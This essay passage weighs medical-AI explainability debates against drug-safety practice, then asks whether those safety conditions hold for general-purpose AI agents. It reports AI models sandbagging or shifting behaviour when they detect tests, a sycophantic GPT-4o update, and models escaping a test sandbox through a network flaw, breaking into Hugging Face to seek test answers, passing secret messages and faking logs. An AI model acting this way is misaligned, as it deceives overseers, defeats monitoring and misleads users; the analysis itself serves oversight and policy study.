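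Chan also thinks doctors owe patients an explanation. Patients who understand a diagnosis are less likely to deny it, and those who know the reasons for a treatment can choose better and may be more willing to tolerate side effects. He would allow black-box advice if the doctor can confirm it independently, as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's correction, or if the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

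Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the system's training data, just as the psychiatrist does with the lithium trials. This answers part of the objection. If developers report how accurate the system is for people over 70, a doctor can judge whether to rely on it for a patient of 75. But she still can't tell whether the system's recommendation takes this patient's weak kidneys into account. If it recommends lithium, she can catch the mistake because she knows that the kidneys clear lithium from the body.

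Chan's hardest case is a system that combines scraps of data from many studies and recommends a drug for an illness on which nobody has tested it. The doctor has no trial to check this advice against. London's condition would also rule out the advice, unless researchers had tested the system on recommendations of this kind. In practice, the two philosophers would forbid many of the same uses.

They would still disagree about a system that had made patients healthier in a good trial but whose advice nobody could explain case by case. London has the better argument. If explanations make patients more likely to keep taking their medicine, a trial comparing the system with ordinary care will count that benefit in favour of ordinary care. Doctors can also tell patients how well the system has performed and let them decide. And patients often go without an explanation already. Blackman and Veerapen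 cite an estimate that up to two-thirds have at least one symptom for which they receive no biomedical explanation.

### How doctors use a system

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for a total ban on opaque AI. But they argue that systems doctors can understand may still be better for patients, even if less accurate. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and people are more inclined to reject a program's advice when they can't see how the program works.

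A system that doctors understand can produce better results than a more accurate opaque one if they follow its advice more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque system is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so together they are right in 87.5%. A system they can understand is right in 90%, and they follow it nine times out of ten, so together they are right in 89%. This assumes that doctors reject advice at random. If they could tell when the opaque system was wrong, it might produce better results.

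It is uncertain whether explanations help doctors in this way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to look for damage in chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas that had most influenced it. Other studies it cites found that explanations could make doctors and AI systems perform worse together, and that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) warns that doctors may trust a model too much because it seems explainable, and so miss its major errors.

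London can accept most of this. He asks for trials that measure patients' health, and their results would reflect any harm from doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice. The objection is therefore stronger against people who quote only his remarks on accuracy. It still shows that without such a trial, a hospital can't assume the more accurate system is better for its patients.

### Whether the results carry over

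A drug's effect is also more likely than an AI system's performance to carry over from one hospital to another. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that an AI system can fail when a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. Some programs that seemed good at detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays were relying on text printed on the images or the position of patients' shoulders. Blackman and Veerapen quote another of Grote's examples, a program for detecting eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

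London's condition covers this problem if developers test a system in enough places, but a simpler model may do better in those tests. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) used European and US records to compare models that predict how intensive-care patients will fare. Simpler, more interpretable models kept their accuracy much better when researchers moved them to another hospital. Complex models did better only with large amounts of local data.

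This result also weakens an argument by Blackman and Veerapen. They reason that requiring a model to be explainable can't improve the best achievable accuracy, because explainable models are only some of all possible models. This is true of the best model that could exist, but engineers have to find a good one with the data they have, and a simpler kind of model may be easier to get right.

Stier points out that, unlike lithium, some AI systems change after regulators have approved them because they keep learning from new data. Doctors may therefore learn little about this year's version from a test of last year's. Regulators could require developers to stop a system from learning after approval, or to test each new version. Stier adds that even a fixed system may give unreliable advice if it starts drawing on new sources of information.

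He also objects that a system's success across a population doesn't prove that it will help a particular patient. This is equally true of lithium, which psychiatrists have to prescribe before they can find out whether it works for someone.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) accepts individual unexplained answers. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he treats each such answer as a debt, and he gives three reasons to worry about these debts building up.

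A system without a theory has gaps that nobody knows about. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole. Researchers have used similar changes to fool programs that classify skin growths. London's tests might miss such failures, because these images rarely occur unless someone makes them on purpose.

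Systems also affect each other. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used simple programs to price a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would cost $1.7 million after 41 rounds, and the cheaper copy did reach that price. Each rule made sense separately, and the sellers could have explained both.

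Zittrain's last reason is that people may stop looking for theories. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that work. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has decided to move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, which gives this some support. But many researchers, including Simon and colleagues, are still working on a theory of deep learning.

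### Counting interactions

Zittrain says that as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must grow exponentially. For n drugs, the number of pairs is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2. The table also gives the number of larger combinations.

| Combinations to test | 10 drugs | 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 4,950 |
| Groups of three | 120 | 161,700 |
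| All groups of two or more | 1,013 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Going from 10 drugs to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110, so the number of tests does grow faster than the number of drugs. But it grows exponentially only if researchers have to test groups of every size, because each new drug then roughly doubles the total. Few patients take more than a handful of drugs at once. Five drugs form 10 pairs, and 26 combinations of two or more in all.

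Pharmacologists can avoid testing many pairs of drugs for interactions if they know how each drug leaves the body. Many interactions happen because one drug changes how fast the liver or kidneys remove another. Testing each of 100 drugs on ten liver enzymes takes 1,000 experiments, while testing every pair takes 4,950. The enzyme tests won't reveal every interaction, but researchers can run them without knowing why any of the drugs works.

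Engineers have no comparable short list of the ways AI systems can affect each other, so Zittrain's concern is more serious for AI than for drugs. London's condition does not address this concern because it applies to one system and one task at a time. A hospital might use ten systems that had each passed their tests, with some acting on the results of others. Researchers could run a trial of all ten together, but if developers updated each system four times a year, the hospital would have a new combination about every nine days.

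Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Developers of widely used systems would have to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them, much as inventors must publish an invention to get a patent. Researchers could then start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm. He sees no need to study low-risk systems, such as an AI that invents pizza recipes.

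## Whether the safety conditions hold for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can attempt almost any task a person could do with text or a computer, from writing a letter to repairing software. People call a model an agent when it carries out such tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Today's models meet some of the eight conditions that helped make lithium and anaesthesia safer, and companies or governments could do more to meet several others. The hardest condition to meet is that a failure should affect only one user, because millions of people use copies of the same model.

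### Short records

AI models don't stay the same for long, since companies replace them within months. Some models also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

A new version therefore has only a short record. Suppose it completes a million tasks in its first week without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on tasks like these is unlikely to be above 3 in a million. But a kind of task that comes up once in 100,000 uses will have come up only about ten times, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A week's record also can't include harms that take a month to appear.

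Counting versions instead of tasks gives an even weaker result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Even if all five had gone well, the chance of a serious fault in the next one could have been as high as 45%.

A company could leave one version of a model unchanged for years, but its customers would miss out on improvements, and people would still find new uses for it. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

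### Limits on use

Modafinil's label lists a daily dose and three conditions the drug treats. Companies forbid certain uses of a general-purpose model but otherwise offer it for almost any task, including tasks nobody has tested it on.

In April 2026 Anthropic placed limits on its model Claude Mythos Preview that were more like those on a drug. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners that received access, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The terms of access allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting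 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

About two months later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not designed to be safe for general use, according to *Behold Mythos!*. This is similar to selling a mild painkiller in shops and a stronger one on prescription.

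It is only a partial counterpart, though. Anthropic chose to restrict the model although its own safety policy did not require it, and the company knew which danger it was guarding against. A restriction on hacking does little about a fault that nobody has recognised, and a contract limits how customers may use a model without changing its capabilities.

### Warning indicators

Companies monitor their models for signs of danger. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos Preview for behaviour that might damage internal systems before its staff began using the model widely. The company also studied the model's internal activity during various kinds of misconduct. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra. The model had reached a threshold at which OpenAI thought it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks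 by itself, and the company wanted stronger security before resuming the work.

Such a threshold works somewhat like a lithium test, because both let people act on a measurement before harm occurs. But the threshold measures what a model can do, and conduct is harder to measure. Testing a patient's blood doesn't change the lithium level in it, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model can also behave worse than usual if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

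*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports signs of the problem in 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it is not confined to the leading companies' models. It is less clear how much the problem distorts test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The first finding is only partly reassuring, because a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

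### Tracing harm to its source

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated network. Only one service on that network could fetch software from outside, and the models used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They apparently targeted Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

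Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own test until days later. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are unreliable as a warning of harm and make it harder to trace.

Lawmakers have begun to require developers to report such events, but the rules cover few of them. California's reporting rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, are in Senate Bill 53. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White.

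| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual time limit | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What the state reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

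Both states keep the individual reports out of public records. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident that California covers, and New York's are much the same. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which New York defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The second is theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, and the third is loss of control of a model. New York counts these two only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which New York counts only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

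A California official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. This is a weakness, because near misses often let people learn with little harm done. Anaesthetists, for example, learned a great deal from disconnected tubes that somebody noticed in time.

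Drug regulators collect far more. American manufacturers also have 15 days to report a serious harm that is not on a drug's label, but they must do so even if only one patient is affected and nobody has proved that the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can report suspected harms too. The public can also report AI incidents to both states, but only the same severe kinds. The nearest counterpart to a database of drug harms is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of many kinds of failure. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort these reports by cause and severity. As with drugs, the number of reports doesn't show how often harm occurs.

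Neither system would easily reveal that a chatbot was making a common problem such as depression slightly worse. If companies and users agreed to share the data, researchers could look for this by comparing users' health records with those of similar people, as they did for rofecoxib.

California may widen its incident-reporting rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations that include broader incident reporting.

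### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, programming, personality and other qualities, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery, so the fault could have made users like the update more.

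OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Zittrain's concern about untested combinations can therefore apply even within a single model.

The company finished the release on 25 April and spent the next two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

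This was a common-cause failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and one fault in training could affect any of them who used the new version. Companies can reduce the danger by releasing an update to a few people first, but even 1% of 500 million is five million people. A small trial also helps only if it measures the right thing, and OpenAI's trial did not.

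The same central control let OpenAI remove the fault within about five days of the first release. By contrast, a new drug's serious harms can take years to emerge, and withdrawing the drug means reaching many doctors, pharmacies and patients.

However, OpenAI could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice, and stopping an agent doesn't undo a break-in. OpenAI could restore the old version only because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and the California state senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that countless such models are already freely available.

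### Safety margins and independent records

Engineers can compare the load on a bridge with the load it can bear, but nobody has a similar scale for how close a model is to serious misconduct, and any safety margin may shrink as models improve. Developers can limit what an agent can reach, but the models got out of OpenAI's isolated network through its only route to the outside. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview to be low but warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

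Records are better. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn customers away, store conversations and count every use, which no seller of paracetamol can do. But the company that profits from the model also holds the evidence about it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, could examine both Alaska Airlines' maintenance and the regulator that had approved it.

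California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify safety. The November recommendations would add compulsory independent testing and let the state order a dangerous model shut down. These measures could help with access, records and reversal for models that companies run themselves. They would do much less about copies people have already downloaded.

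### Tests that no patient could undergo

AI developers can also copy a model exactly and test it millions of times, which doctors can't do with a patient. A long series of tests without a failure is good evidence that failures are rare, as long as the runs are independent and real use resembles the tests.

Developers can also ask the old and new versions of a model the same questions. If they repeat each question enough times to allow for chance, any remaining difference in the answers comes from the update. Researchers studying paracetamol in pregnancy had to compare siblings to get even a rough version of this control. Once developers fix a fault, they can send the fix to everyone who uses the model through their service.

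Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This might eventually make tests more trustworthy, although the method may not work on behaviour that arose by accident rather than through deliberate training.

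These large advantages make it reasonable to expect that developers can find many faults before release, but someone has to think of the right test. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery a million times, and it had discussed the risk for a while, but its release process did not include such a test. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 500 failures a week if 500 million people each used a model once a week.

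### Narrow systems and general agents

The older practices are close precedents for a narrow AI system, such as one that looks for a single disease in chest X-rays. It can miss the disease or raise a false alarm, and a hospital can count both by comparing its answers with later diagnoses. The hospital can keep the same version, use it only on patients like those in the tests, and go back to relying on radiologists if it starts to fail. This is roughly what London's condition requires.

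A general agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list its possible errors in the same way. When OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, the models broke into a company that was not part of the test. Scaling laws don't predict such acts, and training in good behaviour often generalises poorly to new situations. The table compares the two kinds of system, and its entries are judgements, as they were for the six older practices.

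| Condition | Narrow X-ray system | General agent today | Could a general agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing people rely on stays the same | Partly | No | Partly, if companies keep versions for longer |
| Exposure has a limit | Yes | Partly | Yes, if companies restrict its tasks and access |
| A warning indicator exists | Yes | Partly | Uncertain while models can detect tests |
| Harm is quick and traceable | Partly | Partly | Partly, with wider reporting |
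| A failure stays with one case | Partly | No | Not while millions of people share one model |
| The safety margin is ample | Partly | Unknown | Not until someone can measure it |
| People can stop or reverse it | Mostly | Partly | Partly, but not for downloaded copies |
| Trained people control it and keep records | Yes | Partly | Yes, except for downloaded copies |

Containment and a usable warning indicator seemed the most important conditions in the older practices. General agents do not meet the containment condition and only partly meet the warning condition. Narrow systems can also share faults, since many hospitals may buy the same one, but each fault can do only a few kinds of damage.

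The difference depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A hospital could take a general-purpose model, keep to one version, disconnect it from the internet and use it only to summarise letters that a doctor then checks. That would be close to a narrow system, and a good record would be real evidence that the hospital could keep using it this way. If the hospital later let the same model order tests and write to patients by itself, the thousands of good summaries would be very weak evidence that this was safe.
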